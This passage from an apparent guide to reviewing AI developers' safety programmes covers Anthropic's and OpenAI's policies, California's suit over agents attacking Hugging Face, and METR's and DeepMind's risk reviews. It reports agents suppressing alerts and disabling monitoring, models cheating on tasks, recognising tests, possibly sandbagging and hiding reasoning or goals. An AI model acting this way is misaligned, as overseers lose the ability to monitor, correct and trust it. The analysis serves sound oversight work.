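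The other grades are "kept", "broken", "untestable" and "not triggered". "Not triggered" is for duties whose conditions never arose. For instance, Anthropic has promised to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Counting that promise as kept in a year when Anthropic had no such lead would make its record look better than it was.

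In its reply, the company may produce a missing file or show that the reviewers misread a log. Reviewers should change a grade only if they receive new evidence or find that they made a mistake, and they should keep a list of the changes.

### Eight commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI

Six of the commitments below come from Anthropic's current policy. One comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the safeguards the company expects to need for more capable models. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) quotes this commitment. The last comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes the research, internal deployment and external deployment stages of a model's life.

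| Commitment | Evidence | How reviewers can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, on its models as of a date no more than 30 days earlier | Publication dates, coverage dates and a list of deployed models | From records |
| Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analysed publicly | Date of the determination, date of publication and earlier test results | From records for the 30 days; by judgement for whether the determination came late |
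| The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve each risk report. The board and the trustees must also approve it if a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in the decision to go ahead | Signed approvals and the report's argument | From records for the signatures; by judgement for "major role" |
| Anthropic gets an outside review if a risk report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted | Written conclusions on both conditions, with the reasons | Only by judgement |
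| Staff can report noncompliance to more than one person, the board gets quarterly updates, and nobody suffers for reporting | Reporting policy, board papers, pay and promotion records, interviews | From records for the channels and updates; by judgement for retaliation |
| Anthropic puts "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk | No agreed amount of effort | Too vague to test |
| OpenAI halts development of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards | Capability assessments, training logs and the written safeguards | By judgement for the capability; from records for the halt |
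| OpenAI completes a safety review before a model moves to the next stage | Dated reviews, and server records of when each model moved | From records |

The timing of risk reports is the easiest requirement to test. If a report describes Anthropic's models as of July 15, the company must publish it by August 14. Reviewers learn more by comparing the report with the list of models that were public on July 15, because a report published on time could still omit a model.

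The 30-day limit for internal models is easier to avoid. The period starts when Anthropic makes its determination, so managers could delay publication by putting off the meeting where they decide. Suppose a model's test scores jumped on May 3 and the managers met on June 20. Publication on July 15 would meet the deadline, although 48 days passed before the period began. Reviewers should grade the promise as kept and report the 48 days next to the grade.

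Reviewers can check the staff reporting channels by submitting a harmless test report and seeing who receives it. Anthropic (2026) announced in March that it had added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might break the policy. Reviewers should ask how many people have used each one. If nobody has, they should find out in interviews whether staff know about the channels and trust them.

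### Disputes over what a promise meant

Anthropic changed its policy four times in the first half of 2026, so reviewers covering that period would need five versions. They should test each change as well as the decisions made under each version. Under the current version, every step of a change leaves records: the chief executive and the responsible official propose it, the board approves it after consulting the trustees, and Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect.

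When a company changes a rule, reviewers should also ask whether it was about to break the old one. Until July 8, for example, Anthropic had to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic's explanation, that some details are too sensitive to share with most of a growing workforce, is plausible. But if a company drops a rule a week before that rule would have delayed a release, reviewers should report it.

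On August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated back to 2023, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. The old thresholds may well fit new models badly, but reviewers should still judge decisions about Astra against the old text until OpenAI adopts a new one. They should then compare what each version would have required.

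Other promises give the company so much discretion that it can hardly break them. In its November account of its procedures, OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI could skip the group every time without breaking this commitment. Reviewers can check whether the right person made each decision, had the relevant evidence and recorded the reasons at the time. They can also compare similar cases. If OpenAI consulted the group on nine models but not the tenth, reviewers should ask why.

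Some duties begin only when a model has a certain capability, and the company decides whether it does. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as having High cybersecurity capability, although OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project claimed that a High rating required safeguards against a model that deceives or sabotages its developers, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

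*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous" and saying the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the safety report published with the model. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on proxy tests and expert judgement.

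A reviewer could break this dispute into four questions:

- What did the framework require on the day of release?
- Had OpenAI's staff interpreted it that way before this model came along?
- Did they test the model's autonomy before releasing it?
- Were the tests good enough?

The safety report is weak evidence on the second question because OpenAI published it with the model it needed to justify. A message from months earlier in which staff applied the same interpretation would be much stronger evidence. If the text allows two readings, the reviewers should give a grade for each and say which one an informed outsider would have adopted. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the text was unambiguous. The fourth question is about competence, so the experts on the team should answer it.

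The attack on Hugging Face in July renewed the argument. Under the framework, a model is Critical if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Several AI safety experts told Nolan that the models responsible seemed to meet the definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed but conceded that the wording left room for dispute. The definition mentions previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the agents may not have exploited the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models were Critical.

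A company can prevent some of these disputes by deciding in advance what to do when it is unsure. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to get an outside review of a risk report only if the trustees request one or the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, so doubt alone is no longer enough to require action.

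Anthropic already had reason for doubt before the change. On February 10, 2026, it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, but said that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". A reviewer would have had to ask whether such an assessment met the standard in version 2.2. Anthropic also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it is sensible for any developer to do the extra work in doubtful cases.

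A company can also keep a promise to the letter while defeating its purpose. OpenAI's framework says it will halt development until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would let OpenAI resume development once it had described the safeguards, before building any of them. Calvin took the framework to mean that OpenAI must put the safeguards in place first, as most readers probably would. If a company did take advantage of such wording, reviewers should grade the promise as kept and say that the company had defeated its purpose. Calling it broken would start an argument about wording that the company would probably win.

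### Anthropic's earlier reviews and its lapses in 2024

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, like version 3, promised an outside review of the company's procedures. The current clause limits the yearly review to procedure, "not substantive outcomes", and doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result or name the reviewer. As of May 26, 2026, Anthropic's policy updates page includes no result from such a review. Anthropic may have commissioned one without announcing it there, so a new review team should begin by asking for any earlier reports.

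Version 2.2 also provided for outside experts to comment on the company's reports about capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic generally wanted these comments to improve its future methods. Only when the stakes were high would the chief executive and the responsible official probably seek them before making a decision. Version 3 gave outsiders a more formal role, reviewing whole risk reports.

At the same time, compliance reviewers have less to test under version 3. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that it had the required safeguards. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". GovAI considers the roadmap and the risk reports valuable but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also argues that being honest about a company's constraints is better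 than making promises the company will not keep. That is a fair defence of the change, but a clean compliance review of version 3 is still weaker evidence of safety than a clean review of version 2.2 would have been.

The older policy also required Anthropic to test models without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, a rule that Tarn's framework lacked. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to document its evaluations but lets the company choose the method.

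Detailed rules also lead to more breaches, some of them trivial. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of its first policy in four ways:

- It completed a round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some evaluations lacked basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step.
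- Evaluations in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin in the policy, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic concluded that all four breaches posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for publishing them, but a company should not be the only judge of how serious its own breaches are.

Accountants call an error material if it could change the decision of someone who relies on the accounts. Similarly, a breach of a safety commitment is material if a reasonable director or regulator might have acted differently had they known about it. Anthropic's three-day delay was almost certainly immaterial, and the company said the extra time improved the tests.

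The missing techniques are potentially more serious, because a poorly prompted model can look less capable than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, and it had disclosed the gaps in an internal report. An outside reviewer could check by repeating the tests with the missing techniques. Suppose the company's limit was 80 per cent. The breach would probably be immaterial if the score rose from 41 to 44 per cent, but a rise from 71 to 86 would mean the company had failed to add safeguards when it should have.

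Anthropic responded to three of the four lapses by changing the policy. For example, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It described a change in its testing only for the fourth lapse, the missing techniques, and that change was to track such gaps systematically. A company is right to replace a bad rule, but reviewers should record whether each breach led to better work or an easier rule, since a company that always relaxes its rules can keep finding itself compliant without improving its work.

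Before they see the results, the reviewers should write down what would make a breach material. They should consider how long a safeguard was missing, whether managers knew, and whether the same thing had happened before. One late test matters little, but if every test in a year is late, the deadline has no effect. A backdated signature is material even on an unimportant form, because the reviewers can no longer trust the other signatures.

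Anthropic's current policy also uses materiality. The company must promptly notify its board when it confirms a report of noncompliance that involves a "material safety risk", but the policy doesn't define the term. Reviewers should therefore read all confirmed reports, including those that managers considered minor.

### Voluntary promises and legal duties

A broken promise and a broken law can look the same in the records, but they have different consequences.

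| Source | Status in 2026 | What reviewers can test | If the company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own safety policies | Voluntary | The promises in them | Mainly damage to its reputation |
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 1 | Whether the company published and followed a framework, reported serious incidents and described its compliance truthfully | The state can seek civil penalties |
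| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Only how well the company has prepared | No penalty under the act for conduct in 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is law | The measures that the company signed up to | It may have to show that it complies with the act in another way |

SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, which Nolan describes as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and focused on transparency. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a problem can sue the company.

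The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so reviewers need to know which document this requirement applies to. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover SB 53 and the EU code, and says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. In February Nolan described OpenAI's promises in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding, and in July she called it voluntary. OpenAI published the new framework between those two statements, which may explain the difference.

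Legal penalties give companies a reason to promise less. A regulator could easily show that a developer missed a 30-day deadline for reporting a failed safeguard, but would find it hard to prove that the developer had not acted "in a timely manner". Johnston complained to Nolan that SB 53 requires little more than adopting a plan of the company's choice and being honest about it. A company can therefore comply most easily by writing a modest plan and putting anything ambitious in a voluntary document.

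Legal caution may not explain every weak promise. Anthropic says it weakened its commitments in version 3 because of competition. It argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic also argues that SB 53 prevents companies from quietly abandoning safety practices later. The law could plausibly lead companies to make fewer promises but keep more of them. Reviewers can measure part of this effect by comparing the legal and voluntary documents and listing every promise that appears only in the voluntary one.

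Reviewers should leave legal conclusions to lawyers and courts. A reviewer can report that a company discovered an incident on April 22 and told the state on May 12. Whether the company broke the law by taking 20 days to report it may depend on definitions that the reviewer is not qualified to interpret.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Companies can also face legal action over statements that no AI law required them to make. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's law against unfair competition, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance. No court has yet ruled on these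 allegations.

The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight. Reviewers could test "constant oversight" as a commitment by comparing the hours when agents were running with the hours when monitors were working. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

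OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models in a flawed environment even though it knew they were dangerous. A reviewer could investigate that allegation by looking for warnings staff wrote before July.

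The state wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger sum. The state's other demands could matter more. It wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

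The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. In its complaint, quoted by the Vanguard USA, California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times, Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents from the other. No voluntary reviewer has that power. But if the parties settle before trial, the public may see very little of the evidence.

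Suits like this one are likely to make companies more careful about what they write. That would be welcome if it meant fewer exaggerated claims about safety, but a company's lawyers may also advise staff not to write down their doubts, or ask reviewers to give their findings only in conversation. The commissioning party can reduce this risk by requiring written findings and telling staff to keep all relevant records. Fifteen other states have already demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. Reviewers should also warn interviewees that a court might be able to obtain the reviewers' notes.

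### What a clean finding supports

Suppose the reviewers split Tarn's commitments into 60 statements. They can test 30 from records and 18 by judgement, and 12 are too vague to test. Ten of the 48 testable statements are never triggered during the period. If Tarn keeps the other 38, the reviewers can report finding no breach in 38 of the 60 statements, or 63 per cent.

A reader can then believe that Tarn did what those 38 statements required in the cases the reviewers checked, and probably in most similar cases if they drew the samples at random. The reader can also believe that Tarn keeps good enough records for outsiders to follow its decisions. The review does not cover deliberate concealment, which Tarn's board excluded from the scope, or decisions made after the period ended.

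The finding is better evidence about Tarn's future conduct if keeping some of the promises required a sacrifice. Publishing a report on time requires little. If Tarn held back a finished model for three weeks because its safety committee had not met, while a rival released a similar one, readers have good reason to expect Tarn to keep its word next time. If none of the 38 promises required a sacrifice, readers still know very little about whether Tarn will keep one that does.

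## Judging the competence of the safety work

Tarn kept its promises and still botched its biology test, so reviewers also need to judge competence. This will be harder than judging compliance, partly because AI safety has few agreed standards. No published guide specifies how long testers should try to draw out a dangerous ability before concluding that a model lacks it. Reviewers have to use expert judgement, as the National Academies' panels do.

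Reviewers also cannot reliably judge competence from the company's record, because serious failures are rare. Suppose a careful developer has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 10 per cent chance. The careful developer has about a 94 per cent chance of getting through three years without an accident, and the careless one has about a 73 per cent chance. Three years without an accident are therefore only weak evidence that a developer is careful.

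Good researchers can also work on the wrong problems. A team might spend a year perfecting a test for deception in conversations while the company's engineers hand more and more of their work to AI agents that rarely converse with anyone.

### Questions for the reviewers

| Subject | What to ask | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Threat coverage | Which routes to serious harm has the company considered, and which did it set aside? | The list matches the tests the company already had |
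| Method | Would this test have given a worrying result if the danger were real? | Every model passes, or every model scores near the maximum |
| Reasoning | Do the results rule out the dangerous possibility, or merely fit the safe one? | Staff concede an objection and keep the same conclusion |
| Staffing | Has anyone on the team done this kind of work before, and do they have time to do it well? | Only one person understands the test |
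| Internal critics | Who argues against the safety team's conclusions, and who decides the critics' pay? | Critics see the report after managers have decided |
| Response to bad news | What did the company change after the last result that nobody wanted? | Staff explained the result away and ran no further test |
| Allocation of effort | How do staff numbers and computing time compare with the company's own ranking of risks? | Most of the effort goes to whatever is easiest to measure |

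None of these signs proves incompetence, but each gives reviewers a reason to look harder.

Mistakes in reasoning are easy to miss because they can sound careful. Anthropic reported that its results were consistent with its model Mythos being unable to replace an entry-level researcher. The commentator Zvi objected to this in *Claude Mythos*, and a reader of his post pointed out that the useful question is whether the results are inconsistent with the model being able to replace one. Similarly, Tarn's 71 per cent on the biology test was as consistent with an expert model that had refused 40 questions as with a model that knew little biology.

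Reviewers can test how much influence internal critics have by listing each objection the critics raised and finding out what happened to it. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, for example, writes its own review of some of the company's risk reports. Internal critics have little influence if a company accepts all their corrections to a report's wording but none that would change a conclusion.

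To examine how a developer allocates effort, reviewers can ask how many people work on each risk. Suppose Tarn ranks theft of its model weights as its most serious risk, but 30 of its 40 safety staff work on offensive replies and two work on theft. There may be a good explanation, since a few specialists can be enough for one problem while another needs many people. Tarn's managers should be able to give that explanation without preparation.

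### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's repeated reviews of Anthropic's written arguments about risk are the best public record of how outsiders judge a developer's safety work using partly confidential evidence. For each major claim, METR grades whether Anthropic presents the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim. It calls a problem "significant" if the problem adds real uncertainty but doesn't overturn the main conclusion, and "critical" if it would make METR reject that conclusion. Grading the reasoning separately from the claim is a good idea because a company can reach a correct conclusion through a bad argument.

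In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal critics' review, sample data from Anthropic's tests of the models' behaviour, and the company's evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability. It then wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it finished the review. That employee's account did not substantially contradict the answers.

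Anthropic first answered on the checklist that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic responded well, but the people who answered the checklist had given a doubtful answer about an important fact of their own company's training, and a reviewer of the whole programme would want to know why.

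METR agreed with the report's conclusion. It mainly objected to the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought a model might learn to conceal a simple bad motive, or to recognise that it was in a test, without putting either into words. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9, after Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points.

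In March 2026 METR published reviews of two versions of the next report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the version that Anthropic sent on February 11. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, another draft by the internal critics, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but had two major disagreements about the evidence:

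- Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial test scenarios and behave better in them, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected its results.
- Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR also had evidence of misbehaviour from its own tests of how long a task each model could complete. It had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and 5 in which Opus 4.5 did, but it had not checked the two models in the same way.

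During the review, Anthropic told METR that some of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about the model and slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Other reviewers should likewise treat an error that exaggerated a danger as evidence of weaknesses in the company's testing, even though finding it makes the danger less worrying.

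Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review. In its second review, which covered the March 3 version, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. It also moved from mostly agreeing to agreeing that Anthropic's usual training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. METR was still uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide such goals from Anthropic's tests.

METR (2026) advises readers to use its review of the February version. This is good advice for anyone judging competence, because Anthropic's own staff produced that version without METR's corrections, which improved the March report. However, Anthropic resolved some of the issues just by supplying a missing explanation, and those reflect poor reporting more than poor research.

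### The May 2026 review of automated research

Anthropic's broader Risk Report of February 2026 included a section on the danger that AI could automate scientific research. The company's argument had three steps:

1. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so it can serve as an early indicator for other fields.
2. Opus 4.6 is not close to being able to fully automate AI research.
3. The risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field is therefore very low.

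METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR began the review on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and published in May. It saw a confidential supplement with the survey questions, details of how Anthropic followed up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from the company's monitoring for signs that AI progress was speeding up.

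Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy could no longer support the second step, because the models were already scoring near the top. The company relied mainly on the same survey of 16 employees that METR had criticised in March. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees could have ticked that box while believing the chance was 40 per cent. A 40 per cent chance would be alarming, yet Anthropic used the answers to argue that the risk was very low.

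Eleven employees chose that answer at first. Three of the others said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic wrote in its report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but it told METR during the review that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one did not answer.

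METR rated the follow-up itself a minor issue, because it saw no sign in the summaries it received that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. The design still seems poor, because Anthropic questioned only the people who had given worrying answers, so the conversations could move the result in only one direction. Some of the other 11 might also have changed their minds if asked.

The wording of the survey may have biased answers in the same direction. Staff could see from its title and opening line that it would be used to help decide whether the model had reached a level requiring stronger safeguards. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that employees could estimate such things accurately, because its own randomised trials had found that people are bad at judging AI's effect on their work.

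METR found weaknesses in the other two steps as well. It thought AI research was probably a good early indicator, but Anthropic had given no explicit argument for this, such as a comparison of how well AI performs against experts in different fields. Ruling out full automation also left a dangerous possibility open, because AI progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

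METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

Most of that reassurance arrived after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. It helps to establish whether the model was safe, but to judge competence, a reviewer should ask whether Anthropic could justify its conclusion at the time. METR's findings suggest that the published argument was not enough. Anthropic had other evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which it shared with METR privately. METR thought this evidence pointed to a lower risk but was still not enough without outside evidence.

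As in March, METR published two versions of its review. The original raises a significant issue and a minor one, which METR removed from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. The significant issue is that Anthropic counted the missing answer as negative. The minor one is that Anthropic's report left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements in the survey question, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. Someone who saw only the main findings of the updated version would read that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence, and might never find out that the company had misdescribed its main evidence. An appendix lists both removed issues, but METR (2026) again tells readers to use the original.

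Neither correction improved the survey itself. METR suggested adding an answer such as "below 1 per cent", using neutral wording, asking more people, and recording how long each of them had used the model. Asking more people would probably help least, because colleagues who have used the same model for the same few weeks tend to share blind spots. METR also wanted the company to track earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power.

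Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review, as it could in March, but it allowed METR to publish a critical verdict without redactions. Anthropic deserves some credit for this openness, but the design of its next survey will be better evidence of its competence.

### Reviewing an argument and building one

METR distinguishes these reviews from what it calls holistic assessment. In a review, outsiders criticise the evidence and reasoning that the developer sets out. In a holistic assessment, outsiders build their own case for how much risk there is, and may start from different threats from the developer's.

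Reviewing an argument is quicker, and it makes the developer explain its reasoning. But the reviewers start from the developer's list of dangers and its choice of evidence. A section on automated research, for example, would not naturally prompt them to ask whether anyone is guarding the model weights. METR also acknowledged after the pilot that it had often assumed Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

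Outsiders who build their own case can look for what the developer left out, as METR did when it assessed rogue deployments at four companies. However, they need more access and time, and can misunderstand systems that the developer's staff know well. METR's reviews were partly independent in practice, because METR used its own tests to reach a view on Opus 4.6.

Reviewers of a whole programme can combine the two with little extra work. Before reading the company's risk reports, each reviewer writes down the five or six ways the company seems most likely to cause serious harm, and what evidence would reassure them about each. The team then reads the reports and looks for what is missing.

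### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A review published in April 2026 shows how much outsiders can learn from a public document. Google DeepMind had published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. It used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

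*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, a total of about four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. The team then used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method in which reviewers go through an argument step by step and look for "defeaters", reasons why a step might fail. They worked out for themselves how severe harm could come about, weighed the test results, and wrote three counter-arguments against the case.

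One defeater challenged DeepMind's argument that a model could not cause severe harm unless it was extremely good at hiding what it did, because the same is true of people working under normal oversight. The reviewers cited two accidents in which ordinary checks failed and nobody needed to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

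CrowdStrike is a good counterexample. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that its oversight is better than CrowdStrike's was, but it would then have to describe that oversight, which its safety case did not do in any detail.

The reviewers judged the test results by asking how much more likely they would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. The results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weak support to the broader claim that it lacked this stealth ability in real use. For example, the model might have deliberately done badly in the tests, or it might have had tools in real use that it lacked in the tests.

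Much of the rest of the review concerns information that DeepMind had not published. Barrett and colleagues turn these gaps into recommendations.

| Subject | What the reviewers could not tell | What a developer should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment or wrote it as research | The decision that the case supports |
| Harm | What counts as "severe" | A definition with a threshold, and the reason for it |
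| System | Whether the claim covers the model alone or also its tools, memory and filters | A description of everything the claim covers |
| Setting | Whether "internal deployment" means DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | Who uses the model, for what, and under what oversight |
| Hazards | How DeepMind searched for ways the system could cause harm | The analysis of hazards and the safety requirements that follow from it |
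| Remaining doubts | Why DeepMind accepted the weaknesses it listed itself | An estimate of each remaining risk and a reason for accepting it |
| Expiry | Which changes to the model would make the case invalid | The conditions under which the case no longer holds |

If a developer must keep some evidence confidential, they want the developer to say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

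The reviewers acknowledge that their review is limited. They applied the standards for a document that supports a deployment decision, although DeepMind may have meant it as research. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a sensible way to counter a developer's optimism but can make reviewers less alert to good answers. Most importantly, outsiders cannot tell whether a missing hazard analysis was never done or just never published. The gaps are therefore strong evidence about the published argument but weak evidence about DeepMind's safety work.

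One counter-argument applies to reviews of any developer. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices want evidence about the organisation and processes behind a product, as well as tests of the product itself.

### Grading companies from outside

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers far more subjects than METR or the DeepMind reviewers did, but with much less access. For the summer edition, the institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 on nine companies across 37 indicators. The indicators were grouped into six subjects, such as risk assessment and governance. Most of the evidence was public, and five of the companies also answered a survey.

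Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, graded the companies on the subjects they knew best. They decided how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

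Experts can judge a good deal from public evidence. The panel saw that safety frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds, that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that nobody outside DeepMind can tell which internal body could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. It also noted that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help people cause harm. Because the panel used the same list of questions for every company, it noticed gaps that a reviewer of a single report might never have thought of.

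The institute cannot check whether companies' statements are true, and it says that it often cannot separate poor transparency from poor safety work. It also warns that it may undervalue safety culture and that it has too little information to judge how well companies protect their model weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did at least as well on information sharing as on any other subject. These companies may be better at sharing information than at reducing risk, but a panel that relies on disclosures would probably get that result even if they were not.

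Some indicators have little to do with competence, such as whether a company endorsed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could refuse to sign and still run excellent tests. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C means that every expert gave a C or that some gave a B and others a D.

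The Index is therefore most useful at the start of a programme-level review. Reviewers can base questions on its low grades, then use their access to find out whether the company has done the apparently missing work without publishing it.

### From sound reports to a sound programme

Even if a developer eventually has good outside reviews of its reports on sabotage, automated research and biological weapons, its board could not conclude from them that the safety programme as a whole is sound.

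Small chances of error add up across reports. Suppose Tarn publishes six risk reports and each has a 90 per cent chance of being sound. If their errors are independent, the chance that all six are sound is 53 per cent.

Errors in different reports are often correlated because the reports share evidence. Anthropic used its survey of 16 employees both in the report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 and in the section on automated research, so both conclusions depended on the same badly designed question. A board that saw the reports agree might have mistaken this for independent confirmation.

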